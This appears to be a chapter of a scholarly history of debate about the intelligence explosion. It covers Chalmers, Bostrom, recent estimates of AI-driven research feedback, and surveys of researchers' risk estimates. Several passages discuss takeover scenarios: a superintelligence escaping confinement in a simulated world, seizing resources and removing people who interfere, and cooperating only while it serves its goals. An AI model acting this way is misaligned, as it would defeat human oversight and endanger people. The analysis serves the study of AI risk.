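By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to try to use data to estimate the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power. They pointed out that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because progress might still slow down even if machines took over AI research completely.

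Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates on its own only if the product is greater than 1.

1. *The return to research* is how much faster AI algorithms improve, in percentage terms, for each percentage increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
2. *The help that AI gives to research* is the proportional increase in research effort when models become one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
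3. *The gain in capability from better algorithms* is about 6.5 points on the index for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.

Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

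Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much AI helps research, so they made a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers had very likely overestimated the gain. At 9 per cent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6.

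This result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If research effort still tripled, tenfold growth would more than double the return to research and cut the required 15 per cent to about 7, below the estimated 9 per cent. Correcting for the engineers' optimism would lower that 9 per cent. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, it would be about 4 per cent a point.

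The test is also stricter than Chalmers's argument requires. If the product is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, which roughly matches the proportionality thesis with generations of equal length and would be enough for his 49 generations. Below 1, progress continues but its percentage growth rate falls, and in reality companies keep adding computing power. So the estimate is some evidence against a runaway process in 2026, but very little evidence against superintelligence within the centuries Chalmers allowed. Cunningham and colleagues also thought that AI's help was increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

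Two of Chalmers's other obstacles reappear in their analysis. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. This is his correlation obstacle, with algorithm design as G and economically useful work as H. They also note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is a mild example of a motivational defeater, though the opponents may not have been thinking about superintelligence.

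*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for instance because of investment, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the feedback is strong. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The term "intelligence explosion" has become looser. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, and even for cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Chalmers would have counted a fizzle as a failure of the proportionality thesis.

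Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questioned whether a single number can represent intelligence or research effort. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible, so his model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

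Tadepalli's model is a problem for Chalmers's fallback reply to McDermott, which was that great speed and numbers could make up for a limit on intelligence. In the model they can't, unless the machines can also take on a growing share of the tasks.

He estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates on its own only if both numbers are greater than 1, so this is close to a testable version of the proportionality thesis. His central estimates were 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), but both are very uncertain. When he drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of cases.

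That isn't quite a 49 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will happen. Tadepalli assumed that the past relationships between progress and its effects will hold indefinitely, which is the kind of extrapolation Thorstad warned about. He also left out the computing power that researchers need to train models and run experiments, and a shortage for either purpose could stop an explosion that his model allows.

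The largest source of uncertainty was the rate at which efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the slowest-improving fifth of his simulations, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest-improving fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

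## Chalmers on how to secure a good outcome, and the replies

An intelligence explosion could bring a cure for every disease or the end of the human race, and Chalmers's three premises leave both possibilities open. In the middle of his 2010 article, he asked how people could improve the chances of a good outcome and, if a singularity was coming whatever they did, how they could make the world after it as good as possible. He thought even a small chance of such a large event was reason enough to think hard about it now. He warned that his own advice would be no more than "the crudest of generalizations".

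### Good for us, or good overall

Chalmers began by distinguishing *subjective value*, how good a future would be for a given person and those they care about, from *objective value*, how good it would be from a more neutral standpoint. Some outcomes, such as ending poverty or destroying all sentient life, are easy to judge without this distinction. But suppose machines completely replaced humans and flourished. This would plausibly be bad for us, yet Chalmers saw a case for calling it objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

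Moravec had looked forward to a future of this sort. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk doesn't clearly cover it, since the definition refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that would also describe the machines. So people who agree about what machines will do may still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

Chalmers also thought that an intelligence explosion might be unpleasant to live through even if nobody died, because competition could be constant or some intellectual work could come to seem pointless. He did not try to settle whether a singularity would be good or bad on balance. Most of his practical advice was about what would be good for humans.

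### Why competitors might ignore the advice

Chalmers doubted that people would be in a position to impose safety measures. Such measures may slow a project down or make its results less powerful, so financial, intellectual and military competition would all encourage developers to leave them out. The cadets and staff at West Point had applied this reasoning to states when they doubted that their government would ban AI. Chalmers added that an arms race might follow once governments understood what was at stake. The US government would see a machine more intelligent than any human as risky, but a Chinese one as far riskier.

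The Chinese government could reason the same way, so both governments could believe that the technology was dangerous and still hurry to build it. Chalmers recognised this problem but largely set it aside. His article covers which constraints would help if people adopted them, but has little on how to get them adopted. His worst case, which he put in a footnote, was a "singularity bomb", a machine that somebody deliberately designs to destroy the planet and to build ever more intelligent successors with the same goal until one succeeds.

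### Limiting abilities and choosing values

Chalmers used "internal constraints" to mean features that designers build into the machine itself. The simplest is a limit on what the machine can do. Designers might build an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own, which would probably be safer in the hands of a responsible controller. But Chalmers thought such a system might not be feasible, because the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence. It also wouldn't solve the problem for long, since somebody would eventually create AIs with abilities like ours, if only by emulating a brain. He thought limited systems might still be a useful first step.

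Chalmers spent much longer on the machines' values, meaning their goals, desires and preferences. He admitted that it might be anthropomorphic to assume a superintelligence would have values, but he assumed it in order to proceed. If the first machines value scientific progress, they will tend to build successors that value it too, and the outcome may depend largely on what the most powerful machine values. The people who build the first machines therefore have some influence over the machines that eventually follow.

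How much influence designers have over an AI's values depends on the kind of AI. *Human-based AI* is an enhanced human or an emulation of one, and would probably start with the basic values of the person it came from. Those values are imperfect, but people understand the imperfections well. Some values might still drift. An emulation that cares about its own survival may care more about emulations in general than other people do. Designers might also make many copies of one person or adjust a copy's values. Chalmers recommended human-based AI for reasons of self-interest, but was less sure of the moral case, because people might be able to create an objectively better species.

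*Non-human-based AI* has no such starting point. Designers could try to make it value human survival, obedience to human commands, peace, justice and so on. Chalmers described two ways to do this, each with its own danger:

- The machine could value the fulfilment of human values, whatever they turn out to be. It might then change our values to ones that are easier to fulfil.
- It could value the same things that we do, such as scientific progress. It might then compete with us for them.

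Designers who write a program directly may be able to specify its values. If the AI comes from learning or artificial evolution, they can only influence the result, by rewarding or selecting certain behaviour. Chalmers found evolution particularly worrying, because systems that evolved by reproducing successfully are unlikely to defer to another species.

Yet Chalmers had favoured simulated evolution in his Summit talk, so the route he thought most likely to lead to superintelligence was also among the hardest to make safe. According to *Singularity Summit 2009*, his remedy in the talk was to adjust the simulated world so that traits favourable to humans spread and hostile ones died out. That would select for good behaviour in the simulation, but Yudkowsky's example of the smiley faces suggests that this behaviour may not last once a machine is powerful enough to do something else.

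Chalmers thought a machine could be disastrous for people without hating them. If it valued science and was neutral about human existence, he wrote, "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run". If it valued humans only as one kind of conscious life among many, their chances of survival would be unclear. Even if earlier machines had good values, those values might be lost before superintelligence. For instance, a machine might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world in an emergency, without time to get the successor's values right.

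Yudkowsky hoped that AI designers could prove that their machines, and all the machines' successors, would stay friendly. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first human-level AI to come about this way, but considered proof an ideal to aim for. He also suggested slowing the process down by giving the first machines a strong aversion to creating others. Designers could study these machines and only then decide whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion. He called this "very far from foolproof". Its most obvious weakness is the competition he had already described, because a rival could get ahead by leaving out the aversion.

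### Would a superintelligence reason its way to morality?

All this would be less urgent if sufficiently intelligent machines became good by themselves. Chalmers connected the question of whether they would to a disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason does not determine what anyone should want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant is right, and if intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

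Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He noted several ways to resist the Kantian conclusion without rejecting Kant altogether. For instance, Kant's notion of rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could be very intelligent without being rational in that sense. Chalmers also noted that if reason shapes values, a superintelligence might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational, which would make it harder to control.

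Chalmers's earlier distinction between what is objectively good and what is good for us suggests a further problem that he did not raise here. Even if Kant was right, a supremely moral machine would pursue what is objectively good, and Chalmers had allowed that this might include replacing humans.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the Humean side more precisely as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom made a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

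Hume's view supports the thesis, because if beliefs alone never motivate anyone, a machine could learn everything about right and wrong and still not care. But Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was mistaken. A machine's moral beliefs might motivate it to some extent, but a stronger desire could override them. A machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

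Much depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom used it for skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, and a machine like him could still be very powerful.

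A critic might object that the thesis follows largely from its definition of intelligence, since an ability to choose means obviously doesn't include an ability to choose ends. The Kantian can also say that no real mind could understand the whole world and fail to understand morality. Bostrom answered that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be excellent at achieving its goals. This is a good reason not to count on a superintelligence being kind. But the thesis is about what is possible, and does not show what engineers are likely to build. Bostrom said this himself, and accepted that they might manage to build a machine that values human welfare, though he thought it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

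#### Why a harmless goal may not be safe

Chalmers had asserted that a machine indifferent to people would be bad for them, but he did not explain why. Bostrom gave a reason with his second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, which developed Omohundro's argument about drives. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the machine that calculates pi would have a reason to seize resources, including those people depend on, and to remove anyone who might interfere.

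Even a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might not avoid this. Bostrom pointed out that the machine could never be completely certain it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, so it could keep using more resources to check. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if using resources had no downside and the machine had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

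Bostrom qualified the argument more than Omohundro had. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also doubted that a machine would remove every inconsistency from its beliefs merely because a bookmaker could exploit them. If it never expected to meet such a bookmaker, or refused to bet, it would have little to lose. And a machine that could not expand easily, or that faced rivals as powerful as itself, might not benefit from gathering resources without limit.

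He ended with a warning much like the one in the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, that a machine may behave well only because doing so serves its goals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once. The warning strengthens Chalmers's case for getting a machine's values right.

### Studying machines in a simulated world

Chalmers's Summit talk focused on an external constraint, which limits contact between people and machines. He proposed creating AI inside a simulated world, observing its behavior, and giving it access to our world only if it seems safe. Wood reported that Chalmers considered this the safest route to superintelligence. According to The New Atlantis's live report, he dismissed constraints on the machines themselves as impractical because nobody can predict such machines well enough, and preferred to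 monitor new intelligences as they appeared and terminate any undesirable ones.

In the published article, Chalmers gave more space to values than to simulated worlds, and wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to get out "almost certainly will". A completely sealed machine would be useless, so people must at least be able to observe it, and the observers could decide to release it. He still recommended confining early machines to simulated worlds while they were not yet far beyond us, and considered this safer than giving them robot bodies in the physical world. He had also become more careful about terminating them. If the machines were conscious, he wrote, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, though people could slow it down while they decided what to do. The reports of the talk are short, so his views may have changed less than this comparison suggests. *Singularity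 Summit 2009* indicates that he had already mentioned genocide in his New York talk.

Roman Yampolskiy, one of the AI researchers in the 2012 symposium, analysed confinement at length and traced the problem to work on computer security from 1973. He thought people should never release a confined machine, even if they had good reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because somebody would probably build an unconfined machine sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

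### A nanny and a contract

Ben Goertzel, who organised the conferences on human-level AI, proposed an "AI Nanny". Chalmers summarises this as a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that would watch for and prevent attempts to build other such machines until people understand the risks better. In effect, Goertzel wanted to deliberately create one of Chalmers's defeaters.

Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that the nanny would be ready in time, because a machine that can reliably police the world is harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence. By the time people have built a nanny at one level of intelligence, somebody will probably have built an ordinary machine at the next level up, and the nanny will be obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but one breakaway group could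 ruin it, and the outcome might be worse than if nobody had tried.

This objection is strong if several groups are about equally advanced, but weaker if one group has a long lead, since it would then have time for the extra work. That group would still have to give the nanny the right values, because a machine powerful enough to stop everyone else's research would be very dangerous with the wrong ones. Goertzel's proposal would therefore give people more time to solve the problem of values only if they had already solved part of it.

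Robin Hanson wanted to rely on institutions that people already have. He compared the conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary one between generations, in which the old want to keep their power as the young take over. He suggested that contracts can help, with the older generation paying the younger to preserve certain loyalties. He had argued in a 2009 blog post that it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share our values.

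Chalmers replied that the comparison fails because machines would be so much more powerful than people. Humans might have nothing to offer that the machines would value more than what the machines could gain by breaking the agreement. The machines might also have little reason to respect human law, and he cited invaders' treatment of indigenous societies as a discouraging precedent. He had already answered the blog post in a footnote to the original article, writing that the machines' own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants.

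Hanson's suggestion would be more promising if machines overtook people slowly and needed the same courts to enforce agreements with one another, because they would then have their own reason to keep the law working. But Chalmers was asking about a sudden intelligence explosion, and he seems right that in that case the law would help only if the machines' values already gave them some reason to obey it.

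### Uploading as a way to keep up

Chalmers thought that if people survived the arrival of superintelligence, they could live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He found isolation unattractive. Living as inferiors might be unworkable, because the machines would be so much faster, and could make human lives less significant. He preferred the third option. In the long run, he thought, people could match the machines only by giving up their biological brains through *uploading*, either by replacing the parts gradually or by scanning the brain and running the result on a computer.

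He then asked whether an uploaded person would be conscious. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before and insist that nothing had changed. Their consciousness must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, fade without their noticing, or remain. Chalmers found the first two very hard to believe, so he concluded that consciousness would probably remain.

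A harder question was whether the upload would still be you. If a scan leaves your brain intact, it seems natural to say that you are the person with the brain and the upload is a copy. It is then hard to see why destroying the brain should turn the copy into you. Chalmers was unsure whether people would survive an upload that destroyed the brain, but he was reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement. He said he would be happy to undergo it if his biological body could no longer keep up.

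The Popular Science reporter at the Summit wondered in *Singularity Summit 2009* whether a superintelligence would want to merge with a species as greedy and warlike as ours. In the article, Chalmers mentioned that designers might build the machines to value our enhancement. So unless people upload and enhance themselves before other machines overtake them, they can merge with the machines only if the designers have already got the machines' values right.

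### What philosophers wrote about

A rough page count shows how Chalmers divided his attention. It leaves out the references and the half-page conclusion.

| Subject | Pages (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4 | 7 per cent |
| Whether there will be an intelligence explosion | 19 | 33 per cent |
| How to secure a good outcome | 11 | 19 per cent |
| The place of humans afterwards, and kinds of uploading | 2 | 4 per cent |
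| Whether uploads would be conscious | 6 | 11 per cent |
| Whether people would survive uploading | 15 | 26 per cent |

The 11 pages on a good outcome are mostly about precautions. Descriptions of a catastrophe probably take up less than two pages of the whole article, while consciousness and personal identity take up about 21. These subjects have some bearing on the danger, because uploading was Chalmers's preferred way for people to avoid being left behind, and he called the question of whether they would survive it "literally a life-or-death question". But most of what he wrote about identity would interest a philosopher who had no fear of AI.

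The philosophers who replied showed the same preference even more clearly. By Chalmers's count, only three of the 26 commentaries were mainly about how to handle a singularity, and two AI researchers (Goertzel and Yampolskiy) and an economist (Hanson) wrote those. Of the nine philosophers, five wrote mainly about consciousness or identity, three about whether there would be a singularity, and one about connections with theology. Dennett read the article as a mystery story that was really about Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Chalmers called this a misreading and wished that Dennett would bring his more serious thinking to the singularity. Yet Chalmers's own reply has about two pages on handling a singularity and nine or ten on consciousness and identity. He admitted that his original article "had the least to say" about handling a singularity.

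Chalmers's reputation and the journal's subject obviously created a selection effect, but people who heard him speak showed similar interests. At the Summit, The New Atlantis's blogger heard many people discussing how anyone could tell a copy of a person from the original. Someone who heard Chalmers at CUNY wrote a post on a philosophy blog, *The Singularity and Simulation*. The writer thought the talk excellent and the general argument very persuasive, so not everyone in that audience was hostile. But the first thought the writer offered in response was about whether we might have evidence that we are not living in a simulation.

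So most of these philosophers worked on questions that the singularity raises but not on existential risk, and counting the replies to Chalmers would overstate concern about AI. Bostrom is the clearest exception among the nine. His symposium paper with Shulman was about the evolutionary argument, but that same year he published *The Superintelligent Will* in a philosophy journal, after comments from three anonymous referees.

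## Surveys of conference-goers and counts of publications

Surveys can reach people who have an opinion but would never write an article, as those who replied to Chalmers did. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers surveyed people at several conferences about when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to end badly. Their numerical answers can't be treated as the opinion of academics in general, because the respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on AI or on global catastrophes, and many attendees did not answer.

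### The surveys

Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg ran the first of these surveys in July 2008, at the Future of Humanity Institute's Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked participants for their best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. They reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) that the median (middle) answer for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5 per cent. Only weapons based on molecular nanotechnology had as high a median. The median was 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic, 1 per cent for nuclear war and 19 per cent for extinction from any cause.

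The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5 per cent. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10 per cent for at least a billion deaths to 1 per cent for extinction. Participants apparently expected some people to survive most nuclear wars, but thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. This is a guess, because the same people may not have answered every question.

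Their advice to policymakers was mostly about nuclear weapons, biotechnology and preparing for disasters in general. They disagreed about AI and other new technologies. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they did not report how many people took part. They also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give a disaster a higher probability when it is listed separately than when it is included in a broader category.

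*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the next survey, of 21 participants at the March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 were actively doing AI research. They were asked when AI would match a nine-year-old at school tests, pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, do science worthy of a Nobel prize, and exceed human intelligence.

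AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, reports in *AGI-09 Survey* that the median participant gave machines a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of Nobel-quality science was 2045, only five years later than for the test. One participant thought the science would be easier than the test, because a machine taking the test also has to hide the ways in which it is better than a person.

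Participants in the 2009 survey also estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a summary for h+ Magazine, that opinions "diverged wildly". Four people put the probability above 60 per cent in all three cases. These answers don't show how many participants believed in existential risk, because some were worried about the machine and others about the people controlling it, and a negative outcome need not be an existential catastrophe.

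Sandberg and Bostrom used a clearer definition at the Future of Humanity Institute's meeting on machine intelligence in January 2011. They defined human-level machine intelligence as one that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked participants to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of its being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150 from 35 forms.

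They also asked participants to divide their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The answers clustered at both ends. Many people gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so this wasn't a split between optimists and pessimists.

Participants averaged 3.75, close to "minor research focus", on a five-point scale of how much they had thought about these questions before the conference. So most of them can't have been new to the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences of opinion about the outcome between philosophers, AI researchers and the rest, though with 35 people in four groups they could have detected only very large differences. They called their survey an informal poll of "an already self-selected group".

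The largest of these polls came in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, emailed about 550 people in four groups and received 170 answers. Two of the groups came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted:

- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in October 2011, whom they asked a year later
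- people at the December 2012 Oxford conference on AGI and its companion meeting on impacts, whom they asked about ten days afterwards.

They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "singularity" because respondents might associate them with particular camps. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such intelligence existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

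| Meeting | Who answered | Subject of the main question | Median years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance | Answers about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks, Oxford, July 2008 | Participants, number not reported | Chance of disasters before 2100 | Not asked | Median 5 per cent for extinction by superintelligent AI |
| AGI, March 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 | Four gave more than 60 per cent to a negative outcome in every scenario |
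| Machine intelligence, Oxford, January 2011 | 35 (about 41 per cent) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028, 2050, 2150 | Most weight on extremely good and extremely bad |
| Philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, October 2011 | 43 of 88 | High-level machine intelligence | 2023, 2048, 2080 | Mean 18 per cent for existential catastrophe |
| AGI and its impacts, Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | High-level machine intelligence | 2022, 2040, 2065 | Mean 24 per cent for existential catastrophe |

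The dates look fairly consistent, but Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between the 2009 and 2011 audiences, which may explain some of the consistency.

Medians like these also leave out people who think human-level AI will never arrive. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 90 per cent date. The published median for all four groups, 2075, is the middle answer of the 142 who named a year. If "never" counted as later than any year, the median would be about 60 per cent of the way through those 142 answers in date order, which could be considerably later. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50 per cent date, so that median would hardly change.

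### What the selection effect does to the answers

Müller and Bostrom's other two groups, which did not come from conferences, were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 living AI researchers with the most citations, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. Because all four groups answered the same questions, the poll gives the best available measure of how unusual the conference-goers were.

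| | Thessaloniki conference | Oxford AGI conferences | Greek AI association | Most-cited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who answered | 49 per cent | 65 per cent | 10 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Median year for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 55 per cent | 50 per cent |
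| Mean chance of an extremely good outcome | 17 per cent | 28 per cent | 31 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Mean chance of an existential catastrophe | 18 per cent | 24 per cent | 6 per cent | 8 per cent |

The groups differ by only ten years on when machines will reach the human level, but the AGI conference-goers' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is three times that of the most-cited researchers. If these figures are typical, a conference survey would be a reasonable guide to when AI researchers expected human-level AI, but a very misleading guide to how worried they were.

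The difference affects the poll's headline result. Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but 115 of the 170 answers came from the two conference groups. When the groups are weighted by size, the conference-goers put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 22 per cent and everyone else put it at about 7 per cent. The most-cited researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 per cent.

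The blog Slate Star Codex later remarked that Bostrom's survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". This describes the AGI group reasonably well, but not the Thessaloniki group. Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, was a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, and Müller and Bostrom described the participants there as often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Those participants still put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18 per cent on average. Perhaps people who like to think about AI in the abstract worry about it more, whether or not they expect it soon.

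Another question in the poll was which kinds of research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation, the route on which Chalmers mainly relied in 2012, was included by 46 per cent of the AGI group and by none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied. But someone could leave emulation off the list and still accept Chalmers's premise, because he needed it only to be possible within centuries, not to contribute most.

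Conference attendance can't explain the whole difference between the groups. The most-cited researchers were also older and more senior, and many worked in the United States. The people who answered may also have differed from those who didn't. If the 71 most-cited researchers who ignored the email had all put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero, the average for the full hundred would have been 2.3 per cent instead of 8. If they had all put it at 20 per cent, the average would have been 16.5, close to the figure for Thessaloniki.

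Nobody knows which is nearer the truth. Müller and Bostrom told people in the invitation that their answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. A researcher who thought the idea silly might well have deleted the email, though they asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

The average is also a poor measure of what a typical respondent thought. If 27 of the 29 most-cited researchers who answered had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other two had put it at 100 per cent, the average would have been about 8 per cent.

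### AI researchers before and after

Polls of less specialised audiences give a rough idea of what AI researchers thought earlier. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

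So about half of the respondents had some concern about a takeover 34 years before the first Singularity Summit. Michie described his poll briefly, and it isn't clear what he or his respondents meant by a takeover. Still, the conferences of the 2000s probably didn't introduce AI researchers to the worry. The computer scientists Michie polled evidently had an opinion when asked, even though almost none of their colleagues had written about the danger.

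In 2006 many prominent AI researchers gathered at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary and voted on when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Goertzel and colleagues claimed that this broadly agreed with their own 2009 results, and that all three polls they knew of suggested that significant numbers of informed people thought human-level AI likely by about the middle of the century. But fewer than one in five at Dartmouth expected such machines within 50 years, whereas the median participant in 2009 gave even odds on a machine passing the Turing test within about 30 years.

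The wording probably explains part of this. "Every aspect" of human intelligence is a demanding standard, and some people who voted "never" may have taken it literally. On the same day at Dartmouth, about half of the 89 respondents to another question thought that within 50 years we would understand the mind's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

The latest large survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. AI Impacts lists 1,714 responses from people who had published at six leading AI venues, a response rate of 15 per cent. The median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI were 2027, 2047 and 2186. The most-cited researchers are the fairest comparison among the early groups, and their medians in 2013 were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The date for an even chance was only three years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2013 one, although the expected wait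 fell from 37 years to 24. The surveys define human-level AI differently, so a change of a few years may not reflect a change in opinion.

Opinion can move much faster than this comparison suggests. In the same series, the median date for an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious possible reason.

Between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The average estimate could still have been lower or higher than the 8 per cent average of 2013. For example, if 38 per cent of respondents gave exactly 10 per cent and the rest gave zero, the average would be 3.8 per cent.

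Selman said in 2015 that a good fraction of AI researchers had come to take the warnings more seriously. The surveys are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because nobody asked the same people, or a similar sample, the same question about danger before and after. They show that by 2023 at least a substantial minority of a large sample of mainstream researchers gave extinction a probability that few people would accept from any other technology. No early survey offers comparable evidence, since the most relevant one has only 29 respondents from the top of the field.

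### Counting papers

Unlike a survey, a publication count doesn't depend on people agreeing to respond. It measures how many people worked on the subject, whether or not they thought the danger was real. But a researcher has to decide which publications to search, which words to search for, and which results are about the subject, and each decision affects the total.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 27 September 2024. Each database returned records that contained certain combinations of words. The main search was for "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction" together with "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and they also included phrases such as "rogue AI". They then reduced the results in stages:

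1. The search found 233 records, 159 in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science.
2. They removed 45 duplicates, which left 188.
3. They checked titles and abstracts, and kept 110 papers that were in English and seemed to be mainly about existential risk and the role of AI in it.
4. At least two of the three authors read each remaining paper, and they rejected another 29. This left 81.

Counting every search result would make the field look almost three times as large as the researchers judged it to be. Even after they removed duplicates, fewer than half of the papers met their criteria. The number of search results could therefore rise merely because more authors mentioned existential risk in passing.

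The count also depends on the database. If all 45 duplicates were papers found in both databases, searching only Web of Science would have missed 114 of the 188 records, and searching only Scopus would have missed 29.

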